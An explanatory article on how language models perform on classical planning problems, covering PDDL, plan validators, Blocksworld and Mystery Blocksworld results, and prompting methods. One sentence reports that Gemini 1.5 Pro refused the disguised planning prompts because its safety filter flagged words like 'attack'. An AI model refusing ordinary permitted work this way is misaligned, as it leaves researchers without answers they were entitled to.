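# How well reasoning-trained language models solve classical planning problems

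## Classical planning problems and how a plan is checked

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Classical planning is the oldest and simplest version, in which the program knows the whole starting situation, each action has exactly one outcome, and only actions change the situation. Its formal study goes back to STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 and that Shakey, an early mobile robot, used to plan its actions. Since 1998, the International Planning Competition has compared planning programs on shared problems, which range from stacking blocks to controlling lifts.

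Since about 2022, researchers have tested large language models on the same problems. These models are programs, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text. The early models failed on nearly all of the problems, but the newest do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition-style problems, while the strongest of three leading planning programs solved 234. Understanding these figures requires knowing what a planning problem consists of and what counts as solving it.

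### States, actions and PDDL

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of GPT-4 with a planning program, defines a planning problem by five components: a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of goal states, a set of actions, and a transition function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. In practice, people describe a state by the facts that hold at one moment, such as "b5 is on b3" or "the arm is empty", instead of listing every possible state. Any fact missing from the description counts as false.

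Each action *a* then comes with three sets of facts. Pre(*a*) holds its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the agent may take the action. Add(*a*) holds the facts that the action makes true, and Del(*a*) those that it makes false. The agent may take *a* in state *s* only if Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is

*f*(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*).

A plan is a sequence *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Starting from *s*₀, it produces the states *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *a*₁), *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *a*₂) and so on. It solves the problem if every action is allowed in the state where it occurs and if the last state contains all the facts in the goal. (Some domains also have preconditions that require a fact to be false. These change nothing essential.)

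Researchers write classical planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. It was designed for the 1998 competition so that all the competing programs could read the same input, according to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a teaching page from Linköping University. A PDDL problem consists of two files. The domain file fixes which kinds of fact exist and which actions the agent has. The problem file describes one instance, with its objects, starting state and goal.

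The standard teaching domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table, one block at a time. The usual version has four actions: `pickup` (from the table), `putdown` (onto the table), `stack` (onto another block) and `unstack` (off another block). In PDDL, `stack` looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?upper ?lower)
  :precondition (and (holding ?upper) (clear ?lower))
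  :effect (and (on ?upper ?lower) (clear ?upper) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?upper)) (not (clear ?lower))))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders for particular blocks. To stack one block on another, the arm must be holding the first, and the second must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards, the first block is on the second, the arm is free, and the second block is no longer clear.

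### One problem worked through

Liu and colleagues describe a small Blocksworld instance that GPT-4 got wrong. Five blocks stand in a single tower, in the order b5, b3, b4, b2, b1 from top to bottom, with b1 on the table. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. GPT-4 answered with six moves. The planning program, given the same problem in PDDL, returned twelve actions. Each move takes two actions, picking up a block and placing it, so this plan also has six moves.

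| Move | GPT-4's answer | The planner's actions | Stacks after the planner's actions, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b5 to the table | `unstack b5 b3`, `putdown b5` | b1 b2 b4 b3 / b5 |
| 2 | b3 onto b5 | `unstack b3 b4`, `stack b3 b5` | b1 b2 b4 / b5 b3 |
| 3 | b4 to the table | `unstack b4 b2`, `putdown b4` | b1 b2 / b5 b3 / b4 |
| 4 | b2 onto b5 | `unstack b2 b1`, `putdown b2` | b1 / b2 / b5 b3 / b4 |
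| 5 | b1 onto b2 | `pickup b1`, `stack b1 b2` | b2 b1 / b5 b3 / b4 |
| 6 | b4 onto b1 | `pickup b4`, `stack b4 b1` | b2 b1 b4 / b5 b3 |

GPT-4's first three moves are legal and match the planner's. They leave b2 on b1, b3 on b5, and b4 by itself on the table. The fourth move would put b2 on b5, but b3 has been on b5 since the second move. Because b5 is not clear, the precondition of `stack` fails, and the plan is invalid regardless of the moves that follow.

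If GPT-4 had put b2 on the table, its plan would have matched the planner's. If one carries out the plan anyway, ignoring that the move is illegal, all three goal facts are true at the end: b1 is on b2, b4 is on b1, and b3 is still on b5, which now holds two blocks. A checker that looked only at the final arrangement would accept this plan, so a proper check has to go through it action by action. The usual scoring gives no credit to a plan with even one wrong action.

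Twelve actions is also the minimum here. Block b1 has to move, and the other four lie on top of it, so all five must move at least once. Block b4 must move twice because it has to end up on b1, which b2 still covers when b4 comes off b2. That makes six moves, or twelve actions.

### What a validator does

A validator is a program that does this kind of tracing. The standard one is VAL, which Richard Howey and Derek Long described in 2003 and which the competition has used. VAL takes the domain file, the problem file and a plan. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), it tries to execute the plan, checking each action's preconditions against the current state. If it reaches the end, it compares the final state with the goal. It returns an error if either step fails. On GPT-4's six moves, rewritten as twelve actions, VAL would stop at the eighth, `stack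 b2 b5`, because `(clear b5)` is false.

*Language Models can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (2024) prints VAL logs that show both sorts of failure. One is from Termes, a domain in which a robot builds towers on a grid, and it lists the facts each action adds and deletes. At step seven the robot tries to place the block it is carrying on the square where it is standing. VAL stops there and reports the false fact, that the square neighbours itself. Its "repair advice" only restates the unmet condition as something to make true, which is impossible here. In the other log, a robot ferrying balls between rooms executes a whole plan without breaking any rule, but VAL rejects the plan because `ball4` began in its destination room and the robot moved it out of there.

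Such messages can be given back to the language model as a prompt to try again. The simulator in *SCOPE* (2026), for instance, extracts the position of the failing action, the violated facts and the unmet goals from the validator's trace, and uses them to revise the plan. Whether a model received error reports like these matters a lot when comparing success rates, because solving a problem is easier with several corrected attempts than with one.

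VAL checks a plan against the PDDL files, but it can't check whether those files describe the intended problem. *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point with the example of a `stack` action, written by a language model, that leaves the lower block clear. With that one mistake in the domain file, b5 would still count as clear underneath b3, and VAL would accept GPT-4's fourth move. This is less of a concern in most tests in this field, which use old, well-used domain files written by people, than in work where the model writes the rules itself.

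The other weak point is translation, because an answer in English must be converted to PDDL before VAL can check it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) did this for the Blocksworld experiments in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*. Liu and colleagues instead counted GPT-4's correct plans by hand.

### Valid plans, best plans and guarantees

Most problems have many valid plans. In the five-block example one could also put every block on the table first and then build the two towers. That takes four moves down and three up, fourteen actions in all. In satisficing planning, where any valid plan will do, this answer is as good as the twelve-action one. In optimal planning it is wrong, because the task there is to find a shortest plan, or a cheapest one where actions have different costs. (In the version of Floortile that *Generating Symbolic World Models* describes, a robot pays 3 to move up,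 1 to move in any other direction and 5 to change its paint colour, so the cheapest plan need not be the shortest.)

Checking optimality therefore takes more than a validator. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), which uses planning problems to train language models, accepts any plan that passes VAL on ordinary tasks, and on optimisation tasks compares the plan's cost with a reference value from a planning program. The International Planning Competition uses the term "satisficing" slightly differently. *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019) describes a satisficing track that asks for a plan as good as possible, though not necessarily the best, and an agile track that asks for a plan as quickly as possible. Work on language models mostly ignores plan quality and speed and reports the success rate, the share of instances with a valid plan. Planning researchers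 usually report the number of such instances, which they call coverage.

Fast Downward, a classical planner used in many of the experiments on language models, reads the two PDDL files and searches forward from the start state. It decides which states to explore first using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. One common heuristic assumes that actions never make any fact false, which makes the problem much easier to solve. Depending on its settings, Fast Downward either searches until it can prove that its plan is optimal or takes the first plan it finds. LAMA, a configuration of the second kind, is the usual baseline for language models.

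Most planners of this kind are sound and complete. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Experimenters limit these resources. *LLM+P* allowed 200 seconds of search, and the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Within such limits, good planners fail on many large instances.

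A language model guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. Checking every answer with VAL and discarding the invalid ones, as Corrêa and colleagues do, restores soundness but not completeness. A valid plan may exist even when the model returns none or labels the problem impossible.

### How hard planning is

Classical planning is very hard in general. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can decide this using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that every other question with this property can be translated into a planning question. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than the better-known NP-complete ones. Part of the difficulty is that plans can be very long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *Intermediate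 Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) shows that deciding whether a plan exists stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has a single effect and at most two preconditions.

Yet planners work, and *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) discusses this gap between theory and practice. Bylander's explanation was that successful planners exploit the peculiarities of particular domains. The worst-case result covers every problem expressible in STRIPS, but the domains people actually write tend to have structure that makes them easier.

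In Blocksworld, finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, but *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) calls it trivial to find some plan in linear time by putting all the blocks on the table and building the towers from the bottom up. A more careful version leaves a block alone if it and everything beneath it are already where the goal wants them. Any plan would have to move every block that this version moves, and this version moves each one at most twice, so its plan is at most twice the optimal length. Stechly and colleagues state the same bound for taking everything apart, but it doesn't always hold for that method. If a finished three-block tower has a stray block on top that belongs on the table, one move solves the problem, while unstacking everything and rebuilding the tower takes five.

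A person who knows the table trick can thus solve Blocksworld at any size, given enough time, but a general-purpose planner does not have the trick built in. In the experiments in *Planning by Rewriting*, an older planner named IPP could not solve instances of more than 20 blocks within 1,000 seconds. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible arrangements, which grows from 501 for five blocks to almost 59 million for ten. A high success rate on Blocksworld could therefore come from general search ability or from knowing a recipe that is common in textbooks, and the rate alone is not enough to determine which.

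### Why planning makes a useful test

Much of the early evidence that language models could reason came from fixed sets of questions, such as school mathematics problems. Stechly and colleagues object that there is no systematic way to make these questions longer and that, because the sets never change, the answers may well be in the models' training text.

A program can check every answer to a planning problem, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible. New instances are also easy to generate. *pddl generators*, a public collection of programs that produce competition problems, has a Blocksworld generator whose only setting is the number of blocks, so researchers can make instances as large as they like. The instances in PlanBench, the test suite on which researchers first showed how badly language models plan, have at most five blocks. Corrêa and colleagues use instances with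 up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

Longer plans are harder to get right because one wrong action makes the whole plan invalid. A hypothetical model that got each action right with 99% probability, independently of the others, and never corrected a mistake would produce a valid 12-action plan about 89% of the time and a valid 100-action plan about 37% of the time. Success rates on instances of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, even within one domain.

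A generated arrangement of blocks may be new, but the rules of Blocksworld and the trick of first moving every block to the table are not. Researchers have tried to get around this by replacing all the names in a domain with unrelated words or random strings. This doesn't change the rules or the problem a classical planner has to solve.

### Six other domains

Liu and colleagues generated 20 instances of each of seven domains from past competitions, including Blocksworld. Several later studies reused the set, including *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first broad test of o1. The mistakes described in that paper suggest which rule in each domain is easiest to break.

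In Barman, a robot bartender mixes drinks using dispensers, shot glasses and a shaker. It has two hands, and each can hold only one thing. The robot may shake a cocktail only when the shaker contains exactly two ingredients. The easiest rule to break is that, to fill a glass, the robot must hold it in one hand and keep the other hand free, and the glass must be empty and clean.

In Tyreworld, the agent changes flat tyres using a jack, a wrench and a pump, which start in the boot of the car and must go back there. The domain has thirteen actions, and replacing even one wheel takes nineteen steps. Plans go wrong in the order of steps, because the agent must loosen the nuts before jacking up the car and can tighten them only after lowering it.

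The Termes robot builds towers on a grid. It fetches blocks from a depot, carries one at a time, and can climb or descend only one level per step. To place a block, it must stand on a neighbouring square of the same height as the spot where the block is going. Models break this height rule most often. They also commonly try to place a block on the square where the robot is standing, as in the validator log above.

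In Floortile, robots paint a grid of tiles in a given pattern of two colours. A robot can paint only the tile in front of it or behind it, but models often have it paint the tile it is standing on. It cannot step onto a painted tile. No action removes paint, so a robot can follow every rule and still block its own path to tiles it still has to paint. In Blocksworld, by contrast, every action is reversible.

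In Grippers, the simplest of the set, robots that each have two grippers carry balls from room to room using three actions: move, pick and drop. A robot can pick up a ball only if it is in the same room as the ball and has a free gripper, so solving the problem requires keeping track of where every robot is and what it is carrying.

In the Storage domain, hoists lift crates and set them down inside a depot. Wang and colleagues left this domain out, so there is no comparable count of mistakes for it. Three of its five actions only move a hoist, and the most likely mistake is probably moving a hoist directly to an area that isn't connected to its current one.

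### Ordinary models and reasoning models

An ordinary language model, such as GPT-4, is trained to continue text and then to follow instructions. It will write out intermediate steps if the prompt asks for them, which is called chain-of-thought prompting, but it hasn't been trained specifically to reach correct answers that way. A reasoning model has had that further training, largely by reinforcement learning, which reinforces ways of working that lead to correct answers. It writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for one. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first reasoning model that researchers tested widely on planning problems. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro use its full allowance of 65,536 tokens, the word fragments in which these models read and write, on some instances. In a long chain, the model can write down the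 state after each action and take back a move that turns out to be illegal. The final plan may still be invalid, so it has to be checked by the validator.

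## 2022 to mid-2024: ordinary language models on Blocksworld

In the summer of 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University began testing whether GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, could solve planning problems. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati recalls that most claims about such models' reasoning were still anecdotal at the time. The group's tests shaped the debate about language models and planning for the next two years, though their scores are now out of date. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solves none of the 360 problems that Corrêa and colleagues use to compare 2026 models with planning programs.

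### How a PlanBench test works

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, objected that most of the evidence for planning ability came from common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model has planned or retrieved something from its training text. Many of these tests also gave the model no exact list of permitted actions, and the people judging its plans often gave it the benefit of the doubt. PlanBench prompts instead state all the rules.

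Each test begins with a program that generates a random instance in PDDL. A second program translates the instance into English, using a fixed template for each kind of fact and action. The prompt lists the four Blocksworld actions and their restrictions, such as "I can only pick up or unstack one block at a time", and then gives the starting arrangement and the goal. A one-shot prompt also includes one solved example, and a zero-shot prompt doesn't. The model must write one action per line so that a script can convert its answer back to PDDL for VAL to check. If the script can't find a plan in the answer, the instance counts as a failure. (Some experiments skip the translation and use PDDL throughout.)

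In one example, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, then red, and then stacked orange on red. VAL accepts this six-action plan, although leaving red in place would have taken only four actions. PlanBench also has a test that asks for an optimal plan, and the same answer is wrong there.

In the solved example in that prompt, the blue block starts on the orange block and the goal is to have orange on blue. The plan is to unstack blue, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on blue. Changing one colour in three of these four lines gives the shortest plan for the new problem, and a GPT-3 model gave that plan. A model can therefore produce a valid plan by copying a pattern in the prompt.

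PlanBench is best known for a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld instances with three to five blocks. Their plans take 2 to 16 actions, and most take eight or fewer. Fast Downward solves all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

PlanBench has eight kinds of test, including plan generation. Another gives the model a starting state and a legal sequence of actions and asks for the resulting state. This requires no search, only tracing the effects of each action as a plan validator does, but GPT-4 answered correctly in 191 of 600 cases. In one of the easiest tests, the model sees a solved problem and then the same problem with the goal facts in a different order, so it only has to repeat the plan. GPT-4 did this correctly in 461 of 600 cases.

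### The first scores and the human baseline

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-3, given one-shot prompts, solved 6 of the 600 instances. InstructGPT-3, a version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, solved 41. BLOOM, an open model of similar size, solved 4 of the 250 it attempted. Neither GPT-3 model solved any instance with five blocks.

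GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld instances, or 34.3%. An expanded edition of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it solved only 75 when the prompt was in PDDL instead of English. In Logistics, a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 instances. The paper also reports that GPT-3 solved 122 of the 600 Blocksworld instances after fine-tuning, or further training, on 1,000 solved examples.

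To find out how hard these problems are for people, the group recruited 50 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant received one randomly chosen instance, the same description of the rules that the models received, and one solved example. They first wrote a plan in their own words and then chose the matching actions from a list, so that a program could check it. The instructions recommended pen and paper, and a valid plan earned a bonus. Thirty-nine participants (78%) found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The other 11 submitted plans with an illegal action.

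The group called this human baseline preliminary. With 50 people solving one problem each, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. In a later study, 39 of 49 people working without help succeeded (80%), nearly the same rate as in the first study. GPT-4's success rate in 2023 was clearly lower.

GPT-4 not only lost track of the blocks but also left out actions that the goal required. Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked its plans under looser rules that ignored all preconditions and never let an action make a fact false. Under these rules, a plan passes if every goal fact either held at the start or is added by some action in the plan. About 39% of GPT-4's plans still failed.

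### Mystery Blocksworld

The group tested whether the models were drawing on familiar text about stacking blocks by keeping the rules of the domain and replacing its words with unrelated ones. They called this version Mystery Blocksworld.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up a block | attack |
| put down a block | succumb |
| stack a block on another | overcome |
| unstack a block from another | feast |
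| the block is clear | province |
| the block is on the table | planet |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand is holding the block | pain |
| one block is on another | craves |

In these words, the problem with the red, blue, orange and yellow blocks begins with object a craving object b and object d craving object c. The goal is for c to crave a. The shortest plan is to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c and overcome c from a. The prompt gives all the preconditions and effects in the new vocabulary, so it contains everything needed to find this plan. In a second version, random strings of letters and digits replace the words.

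Renaming leaves the mathematics of the problem unchanged. If σ is the function that swaps each old name for its new one, then

*f*(σ(*s*), σ(*a*)) = σ(*f*(*s*, *a*))

for every state *s* and every action *a* that is allowed in it. Translating a valid plan word by word therefore gives a valid plan for the renamed problem, and the reverse is also true. Drew McDermott had used this idea at the 1998 planning competition, where he disguised a transport domain to check that the competing programs relied only on the formal rules.

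With one-shot prompts, GPT-4 solved 206 instances in the original wording, 26 when they were renamed with misleading words, and 12 when they were renamed with random strings. With zero-shot prompts, it solved 210, 1 and 0, respectively. GPT-3.5 solved no renamed instances when the prompt was in English, and it usually answered that the problem had no solution.

GPT-4 still did much worse in Mystery Blocksworld when it received error reports. The group took 50 instances that GPT-4 had failed in each domain and returned VAL's messages to it for up to fifteen rounds. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of the 50 in plain Blocksworld but only 5 in Mystery Blocksworld. Its failed plans also helped LPG, a planner that repairs a flawed plan step by step, only in plain Blocksworld. There, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from an empty one. In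 Mystery Blocksworld, starting from GPT-4's plan saved no steps (16.1 on average).

Valmeekam and colleagues inferred that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning from the stated rules should still work when the names change. Researchers still use renaming. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses a version of Blocksworld with names such as `pred7` and `act3`.

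### Ten models in September 2024

The group kept testing new models on the same 600 instances. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported results for ten ordinary language models. The table shows how many of the 600 instances each model solved with English prompts.

| Model | Blocksworld, one-shot | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot |
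|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76 | 205 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 143 | no result | no result |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 68 | 3 | 2 (of 500) | 0 (of 500) |
| GPT-4o mini | 49 | 53 | 0 | 0 |

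Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, had the best score on plain Blocksworld, 62.6%. The best score just over two years earlier was about 7%. No model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 still had the highest score there, with 26 problems solved, although five newer models had overtaken it on the plain version.

Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery Blocksworld result because it refused to answer. Its safety filter flagged the exchange as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". Misleading words can therefore add harmful associations as well as remove helpful ones.

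Eight of the ten models did better on plain Blocksworld without a solved example. The difference was only four instances for GPT-4, but Llama 3 70B solved 205 instances without the example and 76 with it. The models may have copied the example too closely, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. On Mystery Blocksworld, the example generally helped a little.

The group also gave GPT-4 the meaning of each disguised term, such as "province" for a block being clear and "feast" for picking a block up from another. They suggested that it solve the problem in terms of blocks and translate the answer back. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised instances this way, compared with about 35% of the plain ones. Since language models translate well, a model able to combine translation with planning should have come close to 35%.

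### The argument that models retrieve rather than plan

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue from these results that language models in general "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". Kambhampati describes what the models do instead as "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model produces a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text. The continuation may be new and may be a valid plan, but the process doesn't guarantee its validity.

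Apart from renaming, the argument relies on how the models compute. An ordinary model takes the same time to produce each word whether the question is easy or hard, while a program that searches for an answer needs longer on harder problems. The experiments seemed to fit this. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not do noticeably better on instances with short plans, which they thought was to be expected from a system that only predicts the next word. They also found that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them, so asking it to criticise its own answers did not help.

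Kambhampati and colleagues attributed many reports of planning ability to how the models were tested. Solving a planning problem takes knowledge of the available actions and the ability to combine them into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. Models have plenty of the knowledge, they argued, and mistakes in how the steps fit together go unnoticed in tasks such as outlining a wedding, where nobody carries out the plan. In other studies, a person kept prompting the model until its plan was right. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner.

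There were good objections at the time, some backed by data. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, broke down results on PlanBench's own instances by size. With one-shot English prompts, GPT-4 Turbo solved 49% of the instances with three blocks, 32% of those with four and 23% of those with five. Accuracy therefore did fall with difficulty, at least as measured by the number of blocks, which removes one piece of support for the retrieval account. It doesn't refute that account, since small problems may also be more common in training text.

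The form of the prompt also affected scores. In the DeepMind study, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30% of the three-block instances in English and 60% in PDDL. The Arizona group, having found that GPT-4 did better in English, reported English scores for every model, which probably understated Gemini's ability. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that models following PlanBench's original prompt often got the starting arrangement wrong, so some failures came from misreading the problem. It addresses this by having the model first restate the arrangement in a short form, such as "yellow on red; blue; orange". Neither change brings a model near the 100% that a classical planner reaches, and neither study covers the renamed instances.

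More examples and more training also raised the scores. GPT-4 Turbo went from near zero with one example to 43% with 200, on instances of three to seven blocks. Bohnet and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Gemini model on shortest plans from Fast Downward. The plans came from a training set of about 25,500 instances, compared with the Arizona group's 1,000. The fine-tuned model solved 96% of new instances of the same sizes.

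Kambhampati had already argued that this kind of fine-tuning only turns planning into retrieval from memory. The retrieval can't be a lookup of stored answers, because seven blocks alone allow more than a billion combinations of start and goal. But the fine-tuned model had not learned a general method, such as the table trick. It solved 82% of instances with eight or nine blocks and only 34% of a set with 8 to 20 blocks.

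Failing after renaming does not prove that a system was not planning, since it might need familiar words to keep track of a problem while searching for a solution. Changing the names makes no difference to Fast Downward but probably would to people, though the Arizona group never gave Mystery Blocksworld to its human participants. Those participants also had pen and paper, while the models had to give only the actions in the zero-shot setting. Still, GPT-4 failed 90% of the time even when given the full glossary, and getting it to write out each state barely helped on plain Blocksworld. Some loose kind of retrieval was a reasonable interpretation of the evidence for the models of that period, though "approximate retrieval" is vague enough to fit almost any success rate.

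The word "cannot" was harder to defend, because constant time per word limits a model only if it answers at once. A model that writes thousands of words before answering does more computation on the problems where it writes more. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this in a footnote, saying that asking for written steps changes the original question. Seven months later o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's o1, solved 52.8% of the Mystery instances, and Valmeekam and colleagues classed it as a new kind of model, an "approximate reasoner". On that reading, the claim that language models only retrieve still holds, but just for models without reasoning training.

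## 2023 to early 2025: chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting on planning problems

A PlanBench prompt normally asks only for a plan, so the model has to choose its first action before writing anything about the later ones. Researchers had two ways around this that required no further training. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In tree of thoughts, a separate program calls the model many times and searches among the partial solutions it suggests. Both methods had raised scores on mathematics problems or puzzles, but early results on planning problems were poor. In January 2025, GPT-4 matched human performance on Blocksworld using a method developed from these two.

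### Chain-of-thought prompting

An ordinary prompt with examples pairs each question with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds the reasoning between the question and the answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After several such examples, a large model usually writes similar steps for a new question. It writes each step based on the question and the steps before it, and then the answer based on all of them.

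With eight chain-of-thought examples in the prompt, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters gained nothing. A model does more computation when it writes more, so Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra writing alone explained the gain. Having models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required worked no better than an ordinary prompt, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer. The content of the steps therefore seems to matter, not just their length.

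In a planning problem, the natural intermediate steps are the states after each action, which can help the model notice an illegal move. But a chain of thought follows a single line, and nothing in the method makes the model go back and try another. This is a weakness when early choices matter. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 in three steps. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree of Thoughts* that about 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first step.

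### Tree of thoughts

Yao and colleagues moved the search out of the model and into a program. The program starts with just the problem and repeats three operations:

1. For each partial solution it has kept, it asks the model for possible next steps.
2. It asks the model to rate each of the resulting partial solutions, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. It keeps the *b* best and discards the rest.

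After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best solution it has. For the Game of 24, the program ran three rounds, kept five partial solutions and asked for each rating three times. (In another version, which Yao and colleagues used for crosswords, the program follows one branch until the model rates it hopeless and then backs up.)

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with tree of thoughts. Tree of thoughts solved 45% when it kept only one partial solution per round. When GPT-4 wrote 100 separate chains per game, and a game counted as solved if any chain was right, it still solved only 49%. Tree of thoughts cost $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for the 100 chains. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search uses about 70 partial solutions per game and four model calls for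 each, or about 280 calls in total.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) likens this loop to beam search, an older technique that keeps a fixed number of candidates at each step and can't return to those it has discarded. A planner like Fast Downward stores the states it has passed over and can go back to them, which is partly why it is complete and tree of thoughts is not.

A small Blocksworld problem shows how tree-of-thought prompting uses model calls. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four actions. Suppose the program keeps two partial plans, makes one call to list the next actions for each, and one call to rate each new partial plan. Suppose also that the model lists exactly the legal actions and rates the plans well.

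| Round | Plans to extend | New plans to rate | Model calls | Last action of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | unstack yellow from orange |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | put down yellow |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | pick up orange |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | stack orange on red |

At the start, the arm can lift only red or yellow. It can then put that block on the table or on either of the two clear blocks, so the two plans kept give six new ones. The total is 27 calls (25 to 28, depending on which second-best plans are kept), compared with one for a direct prompt. With three ratings per plan, as in the Game of 24, the total would be 67.

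A search for a plan of *T* actions takes roughly *T* × *b* × (1 + *a*) calls, where *a* is the number of legal actions in a typical state. This number grows linearly with plan length, so the search needs far fewer calls than trying every sequence. But each call to a large model takes noticeable time, and planning problems need many more than three steps.

### GPT-4 in seven domains

Liu and colleagues compared tree of thoughts with direct prompting on 20 problems they generated in each of seven domains. They used GPT-4 as of September 2023 and always took its most probable answer. In direct prompting, GPT-4 received the problem in English and wrote a plan, both with and without a solved example from the same domain. For tree of thoughts, they adapted Yao and colleagues' program so that GPT-4 listed the available actions at each point and rated how likely each new partial plan was to reach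 the goal. The program had 200 seconds per problem.

In Liu and colleagues' own method, LLM+P, GPT-4 only translated the English problem into a PDDL problem file, using one example file as a guide. People supplied the domain file, and Fast Downward then had 200 seconds to find an optimal plan. For the domains in which Fast Downward ran out of time, they also report results for LAMA, which can return any valid plan.

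The table gives the percentage of the 20 instances with a valid plan, so each instance counts for 5 percentage points. Where some of GPT-4's own plans were longer than necessary, the share of optimal plans is in brackets.

| Domain | Direct, no example | Direct, one example | Tree of thoughts | PDDL and optimal planner | PDDL and LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 20 | 30 (15) | 5 (0) | 90 | not given |
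| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not given |
| Grippers | 60 (25) | 50 (35) | 20 (10) | 95 | 100 |
| Storage | 0 | 25 (0) | 0 | 85 | not given |
| Termes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | not given |
| Tyreworld | 5 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

GPT-4 solved 17 of 140 problems when prompted directly without an example and 24 when given one. Tree of thoughts solved five, one in Blocksworld and four in Grippers. GPT-4 combined with a planner solved 97, counting LAMA's plans where Liu and colleagues report them.

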